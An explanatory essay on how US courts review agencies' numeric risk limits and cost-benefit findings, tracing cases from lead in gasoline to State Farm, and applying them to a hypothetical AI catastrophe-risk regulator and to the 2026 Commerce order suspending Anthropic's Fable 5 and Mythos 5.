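# Judicial review of agencies' numeric risk limits and cost-benefit findings, and what it would demand of an AI regulator

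## How a risk number becomes a rule and reaches a court

When Congress passes a safety statute, it usually describes the danger in general words and leaves an agency to work out how many parts per billion or grams per gallon those words allow. The agency publishes its number as a rule, which binds the companies it covers much as a statute would. Those companies, or people who think the rule is too weak, can then ask a federal court to set it aside. This is called judicial review, and the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets its basic terms. An agency that capped the yearly probability of an AI catastrophe would have to follow the same process unless Congress wrote special procedures for it.

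The Act was a compromise between the New Deal reformers of the 1930s, who wanted expert administrators to work free of judges, and their conservative opponents, who thought the experts were partisans and wanted judges to watch them. As Yellin described the compromise in *Science, Technology, and Administrative Government* (1983), the legislature sets the limits of an agency's authority, the agency fills in the details, and the courts keep the agency within those limits. Yellin thought this arrangement had stopped working because it assumed that technical questions could be separated from political and ethical ones. Agencies that forecast the spread of pollutants or the effects of chemicals on human cells often cannot separate them.

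### From statute to judgment

The limit on lead in gasoline went through every stage. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears most challenges to agency action, described them in detail in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). At the end of 1970 Congress gave the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power to control or prohibit any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare", but it set no numeric limit. The EPA's head, the Administrator, had to decide whether lead met that standard and, if so, how much to allow.

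The 1946 Act requires little at the next stage, known as notice and comment. As quoted in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (1978), a U.S. Supreme Court case about nuclear waste, the Act requires the agency to publish a notice of the proposed rule, let interested people submit written data, views or arguments, consider them, and issue "a concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose with the final rule. The EPA did more than this for lead. It announced in January 1971 that it was considering controls on lead, proposed a rule in February 1972 with a staff paper on the health hazards, took comments for 90 days and then for another 30, and held hearings in three cities.

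Other parts of the government were among the critics. The White House science office told the EPA that it saw no correlation between lead in air and lead in blood at the levels people were actually exposed to. Comments like that count because they bear on the result. An agency has no duty to respond to a comment that merely asserts a mistake; the U.S. Supreme Court endorsed an earlier ruling that the comment must show why the mistake could have mattered.

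In January 1973 the EPA stopped trying to identify the exact amount of airborne lead that endangers health and argued instead that lead from cars added to what people already took in from food, paint and dust. It proposed the rule again on that basis and took comments for another 60 days. That November, under a court order to decide within 30 days, it issued the final rule with a third health paper and a discussion of the alternatives it had rejected. The rule required refiners to reduce the average lead content of gasoline to 0.5 grams per gallon over five years. The average covered all gasoline rather than leaded gasoline alone, as most refiners had asked.

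Makers of lead additives and refiners then petitioned for review. Under the Clean Air Act such a petition goes straight to a court of appeals, so there was no trial and no witnesses testified. A panel of three judges set the rule aside in December 1974, with one dissent. The full court of nine reheard the case and upheld the rule by five votes to four in 1976, more than five years after the statute was passed. No judge chose a number at any stage. A court can let the agency's figure stand, cancel it or send it back, but picking another figure is the agency's job.

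### The record and the agency's own reasons

The judges worked from the administrative record, the evidence and documents the Administrator had when he decided. In the lead case the record ran to more than 10,000 pages, which the D.C. Circuit remarked was enough to support almost any inference. Appeals courts cannot add to the record. Case (1982) pointed out in *Problems in Judicial Review Arising From the Use of Computer Models* that they cannot hold evidentiary hearings, which makes a complicated mathematical model hard to examine if the agency has explained it badly.

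A second restriction is that the court judges an agency's action only by the reasons the agency gave when it acted. The rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), a case about a corporate reorganization. The managers of a utility holding company had bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Commission was considering plans to reorganize it. Those shares would have given them over 10 percent of the new company's common stock. The Commission found no fraud, but it refused to let the managers convert their shares as other holders could. Its only stated reason was that principles of fairness already established by courts forbade such purchases.

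The earlier court decisions did not in fact forbid them. Before the Supreme Court, the Commission's lawyers offered a better argument, that the Commission knew from long experience how much power managers hold over a reorganization. The Court refused to uphold the order on that ground. Congress had entrusted that judgment to the Commission, which had not made it, and judges who upheld the order on that basis would be making it themselves. Courts are more lenient with lower courts and with Congress. Appeals courts will affirm a lower court's correct result even if its reason was wrong, and Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, notes that the Supreme Court regularly upholds statutes on grounds Congress never stated.

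When the case came back, the Commission reconsidered the problem and reached the same result, this time relying on its own experience and the purposes of the statute. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the order in 1947, adding that an agency must state its basis clearly because a court should not have to "guess at the theory underlying the agency's action".

If an agency adopts a limit of 0.5 grams based on a weak study, its lawyers cannot defend the limit two years later with a strong one. But if the agency loses because it didn't explain the limit well, it may be able to adopt the same limit again with a better explanation.

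### Three findings behind one number

A single limit can rest on three separate findings. Suppose Congress tells an agency to limit an industrial solvent in drinking water where the benefits justify the costs, and one million people drink water containing 10 parts per billion of the solvent.

- **The estimate of risk.** From animal studies the agency calculates that each of these people runs a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of a fatal cancer from the solvent, which means 10 deaths a year, and that the risk falls in proportion to the dose.
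- **The choice of how much risk to allow.** The agency decides that nobody should bear a yearly chance above 1 in 1,000,000. That puts the limit at 1 part per billion.
- **The comparison of costs and benefits.** The limit would prevent 9 deaths a year. The agency values each at $10 million, so the benefits come to $90 million a year, against $60 million for filters.

An error in the risk estimate affects both the limit and the cost-benefit comparison. If the solvent is half as dangerous as estimated, the agency's own risk threshold points to a limit of 2 parts per billion instead of 1. A limit of 1 part would then prevent 4.5 deaths a year, a benefit worth $45 million, which is less than the filters cost. No experiment could show that a threshold of 1 in 1,000,000 is right and 1 in 500,000 is wrong, so a challenger to the threshold has to argue that the agency misread its statute or gave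 no sensible reason for its choice. The cost-benefit comparison is open to both factual challenges and challenges of this kind, because an engineer can check the price of the filters, while the $10 million value for each death prevented is partly a judgment about what to count.

Real rules don't divide neatly into three findings. Not every statute requires the third; for lead, Congress told the EPA to consider other feasible ways of cutting vehicle emissions but did not require it to weigh benefits against costs. The first two findings also overlap. The EPA treated blood lead above 40 micrograms per 100 grams as a warning sign and called the figure "prudent", while admitting that it was no sharp line between health and disease. What looked like a medical estimate included a policy choice, which is the entanglement Yellin had in mind.

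### Two standards of review

The 1946 Act sets two tests for whether an agency's decision has enough support. After a formal proceeding, which resembles a trial with witnesses and cross-examination, the court looks for "substantial evidence", meaning more than a scintilla and enough that a reasonable mind might accept it as adequate. After an informal proceeding, including ordinary notice and comment, the court asks whether the decision was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". Congress sometimes requires the substantial evidence test outside formal proceedings, as it did for workplace safety standards, which the Labor Department sets without full trial procedures.

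In principle, the arbitrary and capricious test is easier for an agency to pass than the substantial evidence test. The majority in the lead case relied on this difference, saying it did not need to decide whether substantial evidence supported the rule so long as the rule had a rational basis in the evidence. In *The "Shotgun Wedding" of Science and Law* (1985), Davis doubted that the difference holds when a court reviews a real risk assessment. A judge who looks for a clear error of judgment ends up asking whether the agency had enough facts, which is close to asking for substantial evidence.

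Davis's asbestos example supports this. The Labor Department had cut the permitted level from five fibers per milliliter of air to two, but gave employers four years to comply, and unions challenged the delay. Experts disagreed about how much harm four more years would do. Congress had prescribed the substantial evidence test, but Judge Carl McGowan concluded in 1974 that there was too little data to apply it in its usual form. He asked instead whether the Department had carefully identified the policy considerations behind its choice. So the test's name seems to matter less than whether evidence could settle the question in dispute. Judges look for that evidence if it could, and otherwise look for the agency's reasons.

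### How the hard look arose

In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case about a highway through a public park, that judges must make a "searching and careful" inquiry into the facts even though the final standard of review is narrow. New environmental statutes were then bringing many technical disputes to the appeals courts, and what lawyers call hard look review developed from those disputes. Case described it as probing on facts and deferential on policy, and warned that this combination is hard to apply to a computer model because facts and policy are both built into it.

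Ethyl, a maker of lead additives, argued in court that "will endanger" required proof of actual harm, or at least of probable harm, from car emissions alone. Judge J. Skelly Wright, writing for the majority, rejected all of this. He reasoned that danger combines probability with severity, so a small chance of a grave harm can qualify as well as a large chance of a lesser one. The majority also gave "great deference" to the Administrator's reading of the statute, a kind of deference the Supreme Court ended for agencies generally in 2024. The EPA had to show the facts its rule relied on, but for predictions at the limits of scientific knowledge it had to give "adequate reasons and explanations", not step-by-step proof.

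Wright then reviewed the studies one by one. In one experiment, volunteer prisoners breathed heavily leaded air for 23 hours a day, and in 18 weeks their average blood lead rose from about 20 micrograms to 37, while a control group's hardly changed. The industry objected that even these men had stayed below the warning level of 40. Wright answered that the industry was in effect complaining that the experiment had stopped before it poisoned anyone. No single study proved the case, but in his view many suggestive ones together gave the rule a rational basis. He also said that the court might well have upheld a decision not to regulate. Judge Malcolm Wilkey, who dissented with two colleagues, read the same record and found sparse evidence, gaps in logic and faulty procedure.

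Chief Judge David Bazelon voted with Wright but thought it "dangerously unreliable" for technically illiterate judges to weigh mathematical and scientific evidence, because judges with opposing views would each find something plausible to say. He wanted courts to make agencies follow procedures that expose their reasoning to scientists and the public. Judge Harold Leventhal, also in the majority, replied that courts would then be giving up their role. He argued that Congress delegates broad power to agencies on the understanding that courts will check its use, and that a judge cannot tell whether a decision is irrational without learning enough to follow it. "Restraint, yes, abdication, no," he wrote. Leventhal had the stronger legal argument, since the Act tells courts to set aside arbitrary decisions. But Bazelon's worry about accuracy is harder to dismiss, because a panel and then the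 full court had divided over the same 10,000 pages.

The Supreme Court soon rejected much of Bazelon's alternative. The Atomic Energy Commission had made a rule on how to count the environmental effects of nuclear fuel waste when it licensed reactors. It published its staff study before a two-day hearing and took written statements, but allowed no cross-examination. The appeals court, in an opinion by Bazelon, overturned the rule because these procedures had not aired the issues well enough. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent in 1978, holding that agencies may add procedures beyond those in the Act but that courts may require them only in extremely rare circumstances. Justice William Rehnquist explained that otherwise no agency could predict which procedures a court would later think best, and every agency would protect itself by holding something like a trial for every rule.

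The justices, however, left open whether the waste rule was valid and sent it back for the appeals court to decide whether the Commission's record and explanation could support it. A court that doubted an agency's number could therefore no longer order cross-examination of the experts who produced it, but it could still set the number aside for bad reasoning. The 1983 *State Farm* decision described what counts as bad reasoning.

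## Whether courts can review the threshold, and by what standard

An agency's statute determines whether it may cap the yearly probability of an AI catastrophe, what it must prove first, and whether anyone can challenge the cap in court. If the statute doesn't give the agency power to set the cap, the agency needs a new act of Congress before it can try again.

### What judges now decide for themselves

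For forty years, a court that found a statute ambiguous had to accept the agency's reading if it was reasonable. This was called Chevron deference, after a 1984 case, and the Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Herring fishers had challenged a rule that made them pay up to $710 a day for government-approved observers on their boats. The statute allowed the government to require observers but did not clearly settle who paid for them in the herring fishery. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Administrative Procedure Act requires judges to decide "all relevant questions of law", so they must find the best reading themselves. They can still learn from the agency's view, particularly one it has held since the statute was new.

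Courts still defer to agencies on facts and policy. Roberts also recognized that Congress often leaves the choice to the agency, either by telling it to define a term or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". A reviewing court then decides how far the agency's discretion extends and checks that the agency reasoned sensibly within those limits. A year later, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a railway in Utah, the Supreme Court told judges to defer to an agency's predictions about environmental effects if they fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness".

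Suppose Congress told an agency to keep catastrophic risk from AI at a reasonable level, and borrowed part of its definition from California's 2025 AI statute: a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The agency worries about an AI-assisted attack that would shut down card payments for a week and cost shops $2 billion in sales. A court would decide for itself whether lost sales are a "loss of property". If they are not, the agency must leave such attacks out of its estimate, however likely they are. The court would defer to the agency's prediction of how likely a qualifying attack is. It would also mostly defer to the agency's choice between a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year and 1 in 100,000, because Congress asked only for a reasonable level. Companies that dislike the limit will therefore try to present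 their objection as a dispute about what the statute means.

### When an agency claims a very large power

Under the major questions doctrine, courts are more skeptical of an agency's reading of a statute when the agency uses it to claim unusually broad authority. The Supreme Court set out the doctrine most fully in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The EPA had set limits on carbon dioxide from power plants that the industry could meet only by moving from coal to gas, wind and solar power. It projected that coal's share of the country's electricity would fall from 38 percent in 2014 to 27 percent by 2030. The agency relied on a seldom-used section of the Clean Air Act that allowed limits based on the "best system of emission reduction".

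Roberts wrote that in extraordinary cases a plausible reading of the statute is not enough and the agency needs "clear congressional authorization". He pointed to the economic and political stakes, the obscurity of the provision, and Congress's repeated refusal to enact a similar program. Justice Elena Kagan dissented, arguing that the statute's words plainly covered what the EPA had done and that Congress writes broadly so that agencies can deal with problems it did not foresee.

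A limit on AI models under a general consumer protection statute would have most of the features that troubled Roberts. If a statute expressly required the agency to cap catastrophic risk from AI, the doctrine would hardly apply. Harder cases fall in between, such as an agency using a statute on safety testing to stop the training of large models altogether.

### How the wording changes the proof

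The phrase "will endanger" allowed the EPA to limit lead in gasoline based on many suggestive studies. Other statutory phrases require a stronger or different justification. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set national air quality standards at the level "requisite" to protect public health, which the Supreme Court has read as sufficient but not more than necessary. An agency with that instruction has to explain why a looser limit would not protect people and why a stricter one would go further than needed.

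"Unreasonable risk" has changed its meaning within a single statute. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the EPA had to weigh a chemical's dangers against the cost of restricting it before it could call the risk unreasonable. Congress amended the Act in 2016 so that the EPA makes this finding without considering costs and turns to them only when it chooses the restriction. (Whether a word like "appropriate" obliges an agency to consider costs was the dispute in *Michigan v. EPA*.)

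The term "significant risk" comes from the Supreme Court's 1980 Benzene decision, which rejected a cut in the workplace limit for benzene from 10 parts per million to 1. Four justices reasoned that before lowering the limit, the Labor Department had to find that workers faced a significant risk at existing levels. They set no figure, but suggested that a 1 in 1,000 chance of death could well be significant and that a 1 in a billion chance clearly was not.

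The difference between these two standards could decide a case about AI. An agency that must find a significant risk before it acts needs some estimate of how dangerous existing models are, and no one has statistics on AI catastrophes. Under a "will endanger" standard, the agency could rely more on the severity of the harm, as Judge Wright did for lead.

### Congress need not supply the number

Companies might also argue that a phrase like "unreasonable risk" is too vague to be constitutional. Only Congress can legislate, and a statute that gives an agency power must contain an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. Trucking companies and others used this argument against the EPA after it tightened its standards for ozone and fine particles in 1997. The new ozone limit was 0.08 parts per million, averaged over eight hours. Scientists knew of no harmless level of ozone, so any limit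 above zero would leave some risk, and the statute did not specify how much risk was acceptable.

The D.C. Circuit agreed with the companies in 1999. It thought the EPA's reasoning would have allowed any limit from zero up to just below the concentrations of London's "Killer Fog". The Supreme Court reversed without dissent in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001). Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the Court had never required a statute to supply a "determinate criterion" for how much harm is too much, and that the statute's word "requisite" gave the EPA enough guidance. But the EPA still had to defend its figures as reasonable, and the D.C. Circuit upheld them on that ground only in 2002.

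The Supreme Court considered a similar question in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which concerned the charges that phone companies pay to subsidize service for poor and rural customers. It rejected the argument that Congress had to set a numerical cap on those charges. Three justices dissented, but under current law Congress could probably tell an agency to prevent unreasonable risks of catastrophe and let the agency decide what probability is unreasonable.

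### Rules, policy statements, licences and promises

The form in which an agency adopts its threshold affects when a company can challenge it, and what the agency gains if it wins.

| Form | How it comes about | Effect on a company | What a challenger can usually do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding rule | Notice and comment | The company must comply or face penalties | Ask a court to review the number directly |
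| Policy statement | The agency publishes it, with no duty to take comments | None until the agency acts on it | Wait for a decision that applies it, then challenge that |
| Licence condition | The agency decides one company's application | Binds that company | Challenge the licensing decision on its own record |
| Voluntary commitment | The company makes a promise | Depends on the company's goodwill and on public pressure | Very little, since no agency has decided anything |

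The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, chose to issue its 1986 safety goals as a policy statement. One goal was that the average person living within a mile of a plant should face a risk of sudden death from a reactor accident no greater than 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents. Americans then had roughly a 5 in 10,000 chance of accidental death each year, so the goal was about 5 in 10 million. The Commission applied the same percentage to cancer risk for people within ten miles, where a background risk of about 2 in 1,000 made the goal about 2 in a million.

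This form suited numbers that engineers could not yet calculate with confidence. The Commission could publish safety goals for reactors and use them to judge whether new requirements were worthwhile, without making every operator prove that its plant met the goals. No operator could be fined for missing a goal, so no one had much reason to sue over the figures.

*Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC* (1989) illustrates the disadvantage. A citizens' group wanted the Commission to consider extra equipment that might reduce the harm from a severe accident at the Limerick plant, near Philadelphia. Federal environmental law requires agencies to study alternatives of this kind. The Commission refused, relying on a different policy statement, from 1985, which had concluded that existing plants posed no undue risk from severe accidents. A federal appeals court held that the Commission could not rely on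 the statement to avoid considering the equipment. The Commission had not adopted the statement as a rule or assessed any particular piece of equipment, and the benefit of such equipment varied with a plant's design and the nearby population. An agency that set its AI risk threshold in a policy statement would likewise have to justify the threshold afresh whenever a company or an opponent disputed it.

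An agency cannot avoid rulemaking requirements by calling its number a policy if it treats the number as law. The Food and Drug Administration had an "action level" of 20 parts per billion in corn for aflatoxin, a poison produced by mold. It described the level as a statement of enforcement policy, but wrote about it in mandatory language and expected producers to obtain exceptions. The D.C. Circuit held in 1987 that the level was a binding rule and was invalid because the agency had adopted it without notice and comment.

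Licence conditions might suit AI better than they suit most industries, because only a few companies train the most capable models. The agency could build a record about one model and its safeguards. It would then have to explain any difference between the limits it set for competing companies.

### Export controls and the limits of review

Congress can also exclude a decision from ordinary review. The main example that bears on AI is a 2021 ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, in *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State*. In January 2020 the State Department removed computer files for 3D-printed guns from its list of military goods, and the Commerce Department took over regulating them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia sued, complaining in part that Commerce's final rule contained a provision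 about files posted online that wasn't in the proposal. A trial judge thought the states would probably win and blocked the State Department's change.

The appeals court ordered the case dismissed by two votes to one, without deciding whether the agencies had followed proper procedure. The State Department's statute says that the designation of defense articles "shall not be subject to judicial review", and the majority read this to cover removals too. The federal government can be sued only where it has consented, and the states relied on the consent in the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). The Reform Act exempts Commerce's functions under it from APA review. Judge Robert Whaley, dissenting, objected that the new regulatory system would escape appropriate oversight.

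People affected by an export control can still bring constitutional claims. They can also argue that the agency acted entirely outside its powers, but the Supreme Court in 2025 compared that argument to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in football. The argument requires something close to a violation of a specific prohibition in the statute, so a company would not succeed by showing that an agency's number rested on a weak study.

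### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used this authority to order Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever those people were. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it turned both models off for everyone. According to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. The order was an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence and takes effect at once, without notice and comment.

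The two sides disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made a cyber weapon possible. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method had uncovered only a few minor, known flaws, that other public models could find them too, and that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Frazier (2026) argued in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* that if the danger was real, other companies with similar models should have received letters as well.

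Hard look review is designed for disputes like this one. A judge would have asked for the evidence about the flaws and asked why comparable models stayed available. Under the *Chenery* rule, government lawyers could not have supplied missing reasons later. If other courts follow the Ninth Circuit, Commerce will not have to answer those questions in court when it acts under the Reform Act.

It is less certain that Commerce was acting within the Reform Act. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that one regulation cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, while the order covered nearly all foreigners. Under the export rules, giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if it "releases" the technology. A Fable user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the model's code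 or its weights (the numbers that make it work). Commerce explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release.

Commerce could reply that a competitor can copy much of a model's ability by collecting enough of its answers. Rozenshtein thought the authority was at least plausible on its face, because answers that help build tools for cyberattacks might themselves be controlled technology. But he noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

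Legion LegalTech, a customer, sued in Washington on June 23 and asked the court to vacate the order. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that Legion invoked the major questions doctrine and argued that no statute authorized the order. Rasser considers the doctrine central to the Supreme Court's February 2026 decision against the president's emergency tariffs. Legion also had an advantage in Washington because the Ninth Circuit's ruling does not bind courts there.

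Commerce withdrew the controls on June 30, after 18 days. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Anthropic added filters to block more cybersecurity tasks and promised the government access to future models before release. Officials did not explain which changes had satisfied them. Legion then dropped its suit, as its lawyers confirmed in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The dismissal left Commerce's power over access to AI models unsettled, and Commerce could send another such letter at any time.

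### Federal testing before release, and the White House accord

Ten days before the Fable order, President Trump signed a milder executive order. Rasser says it directed agencies to develop classified benchmarks and a voluntary process for evaluating models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Later in June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers after a government request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The Cato Institute called the result a "licensing system in disguise" because companies that skip the voluntary tests may expect retaliation.

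The government has not published its criteria. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that there is no standard for which test findings lead to which restrictions. The government might restrict a model only if the model adds to what attackers can already do with other models. Anthropic's defense of Fable would be strong under that standard. Or the government might restrict any model with a dangerous ability, which would make that defense irrelevant. Hoefer sees a serious case for the broader standard, because nobody can take back an ability once it has spread. An agency writing a rule would have to choose between the two standards and give reasons.

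The process became more formal in August but apparently no more open. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026), a post on a personal blog, describes the finished framework as including a classified threshold. If that is right, outsiders cannot tell how much risk the government tolerates, let alone argue that the level is wrong. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* reports that a nonprofit watchdog has sued for information about what it calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime". Such a suit can make documents public, but the judge would not decide whether the threshold is reasonable.

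Some critics want Congress to replace these arrangements with a process that courts can check. Rasser proposes an agency with a 30-day review before release and emergency powers that lapse without a written, independently validated finding. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes letting Commerce restrict a model only based on a written finding by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body that has no power to restrict models. Written findings would give a judge something to review. The Atlantic Council also warns that companies may stop sharing information with the Center if it can be used against them.

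The White House has meanwhile relied on voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for their technical controls and will aim to have independent board committees review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the announced commitments sets a limit on risk. A company that misses a date breaks no federal rule, and a member of the public who thinks the commitments are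 too weak has no agency decision to challenge in court.

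## Linking the evidence to the decision: the State Farm test

An agency that clearly has the power to set a limit can still lose in court if it does not explain how its evidence led to that limit. The test courts use comes from Justice Byron White's opinion for the Supreme Court in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), a dispute over an agency's repeal of a safety rule on seatbelts and airbags. Carmakers argued that a repeal deserved the lighter review courts give to an agency that never acts, but the Court applied the same test to repeals as to new rules.

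### The rule and its repeal

A 1966 statute required the Department of Transportation to issue car safety standards that were practicable and met the need for safety. The Department gave the work to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). From 1967 its Standard 208 required seatbelts in all new cars, but few people wore them. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of Congress, put average use at 10 to 15 percent in *Passive Restraint Systems; The Bag and the Belt* (1982). Regulators therefore turned to passive restraints, which protect people without any action on their part. Airbags inflate in a crash, and automatic belts are fixed to the door and move into place when it closes.

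The requirement changed repeatedly over about 60 official notices. An early version led most carmakers to install an interlock, which kept a car from starting until the people in front buckled up. Drivers hated it, and in 1974 Congress barred NHTSA from requiring or even accepting it. In 1976 Secretary of Transportation William Coleman suspended the passive restraint requirement because he expected public resistance, and proposed a trial with up to 500,000 cars. His successor, Brock Adams, dropped the trial the next year and required passive restraints in large cars from the 1982 model year and in all cars by 1984. Carmakers could choose airbags or automatic belts. NHTSA estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths and over 100,000 serious injuries a year. The D.C. Circuit upheld the rule in *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation* (1979).

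After the 1980 election a new Secretary, Andrew Lewis, reopened the question, citing the car industry's economic difficulties. NHTSA repealed the requirement in October 1981. It still thought the technology worked, but carmakers' plans had changed. In 1977 it had assumed that 60 percent of new cars would have airbags. By 1981 carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent of them, and most of those belts would detach easily. An owner could unhook the belt once and leave it that way. NHTSA concluded that it could not reliably predict a rise in belt use of even 5 percentage points, and that the $1 billion cost was therefore unreasonable. It also feared that people who had paid for useless equipment would turn against safety rules in general.

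The insurer State Farm and an insurance trade association challenged the repeal. They won in the D.C. Circuit, which found no evidence that belt use would rise by less than 13 percentage points, the increase needed for the rule to justify its cost. The government and the carmakers then went to the Supreme Court.

### The four failings

White wrote that a court may not substitute its judgment for the agency's. But the agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". A rule is normally arbitrary and capricious if:

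- the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider;
- it entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem;
- it gave an explanation that runs counter to the evidence before it; or
- its explanation is so implausible that neither a difference of opinion nor agency expertise could account for it.

The opinion does not sort NHTSA's mistakes under these headings, and not all of the headings apply. NHTSA had not relied on forbidden factors. White said the agency was right to look at costs as well as benefits, though Congress meant safety to come first. If NHTSA had justified the repeal as relief for struggling carmakers, no matter how many lives would be lost, it would have had more trouble on this ground.

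It did fail to consider an important aspect of the problem, because it never discussed requiring airbags.

NHTSA's explanation conflicted with the evidence most clearly on belts that do not detach. These "continuous" belts stay fastened but let out enough slack for a person to climb out. NHTSA grouped them with the interlock, warning that people would fear being trapped and would react as badly as they had to the interlock. But when it approved a General Motors version in 1978, it had said the release mechanism would cause no serious escape problems. Continuous belts also do not stop a car from starting, as the interlock did. White agreed with the D.C. Circuit that the evidence suggested the public would not react as NHTSA predicted. NHTSA could change its view of these belts, but it had to explain why.

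The Court did not call any of NHTSA's claims too implausible to be a product of expertise. A prediction that automatic belts would not raise use at all might have been that implausible, but NHTSA had said only that the increase might be too small to matter. According to the Court's transcript of the April 1983 argument, a justice asked whether it was not obvious that people would use a belt more if it came already attached. Solicitor General Rex Lee conceded for the government that there would be some increase.

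### Why ignoring airbags was fatal

All nine justices agreed that NHTSA had to explain why it rejected an airbags-only rule. Even if everything NHTSA said about detachable belts was true, it had shown only that one of the two permitted devices worked badly. That was a reason to stop accepting detachable belts, but not to give up on airbags, which NHTSA still described as effective in its October 1981 analysis.

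Lawyers defending the repeal offered new reasons in court, including that airbags were hard to fit in small cars and risked a public backlash. White refused to consider these reasons because, under *Chenery*, an agency must stand on the reasons it gave when it acted. The lawyers also cited *Vermont Yankee*, which bars courts from inventing procedures for agencies. White answered that the Court was requiring no particular procedure and that an agency need not study every conceivable alternative. But NHTSA had to consider airbags because they were already one way to comply with the rule it was repealing. If an airbags-only rule needed a new round of comments, NHTSA could have suspended the old requirement in the meantime.

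An AI regulator could easily make the same mistake. Suppose it caps the yearly probability that a model helps someone carry out an attack that kills more than 100 people. Developers may comply either by filtering the model's answers or by selling access only to customers they have vetted. Nearly all choose filters, and testers then find that users can get around them. Before repealing the cap because filters had failed, the agency would have to consider requiring vetted access and, if it rejected that option, explain why.

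### Why detachable belts divided the justices

The Court split five to four over whether NHTSA had adequately explained its doubts about detachable belts. The best evidence came from surveys of drivers who already had automatic belts. In Volkswagen Rabbits, belt use was 34 percent with ordinary belts and 84 percent with automatic ones. In Chevrolet Chevettes, it rose from 34 to 72 percent in one group and from 31 to 70 percent in another.

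NHTSA doubted that these figures would hold for the whole country, because most of the cars had interlocks and their buyers were not typical drivers. The congressional paper raised similar doubts about the Rabbit figures, since even Rabbit owners with ordinary belts buckled up two or three times as often as the average driver. White accepted NHTSA's view of the surveys. He thought judges should be most reluctant to interfere on questions such as whether a study's findings apply to other people.

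But discounting the surveys did not show that belt use would stay low. White thought NHTSA had overlooked the difference between forgetting to fasten an ordinary belt and deciding to detach an automatic one. Someone who reattaches an automatic belt stays protected on later trips without doing anything more. NHTSA's own surveys found that many people went without belts because they forgot them or found them a bother, and that 20 to 50 percent of motorists wore them sometimes.

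Suppose 40 percent of people sometimes wear belts, but only 12 percent are wearing one on any given trip. If automatic belts closed half of that gap, use would rise by 14 points, just above the 13 points needed to justify the cost. No one knew how much of the gap they would close, but NHTSA had not addressed the question. The answer also affected its view of costs, because it had called $1 billion unreasonable on the assumption that the benefits might be minimal. One justice suggested at oral argument that each extra percentage point of belt use would save over 100 lives a year. Lee replied that a public backlash could cancel the gain.

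Justice William Rehnquist and three colleagues thought NHTSA's explanation was adequate, though Rehnquist called it "by no means a model." In their view, the agency had good reason to discount the surveys and had explained that the probable increase in seat belt use was small and not worth the cost. The justices disagreed about how much an agency must say once it has fairly rejected the best available evidence. I think the majority had the better argument only if there were many occasional users, as NHTSA's surveys suggested.

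### Acting on uncertain evidence

Lee had warned that the D.C. Circuit's approach would keep agencies from making predictions under uncertainty. White partly agreed. NHTSA did not need direct evidence that belt use would stay low, and an agency may revoke a standard because of serious uncertainties if the record supports them and it explains its reasoning. But the agency must explain what the available evidence shows and why that evidence supports its choice, rather than just declare that there is "substantial uncertainty." Generally, it must also justify acting without first looking for more evidence.

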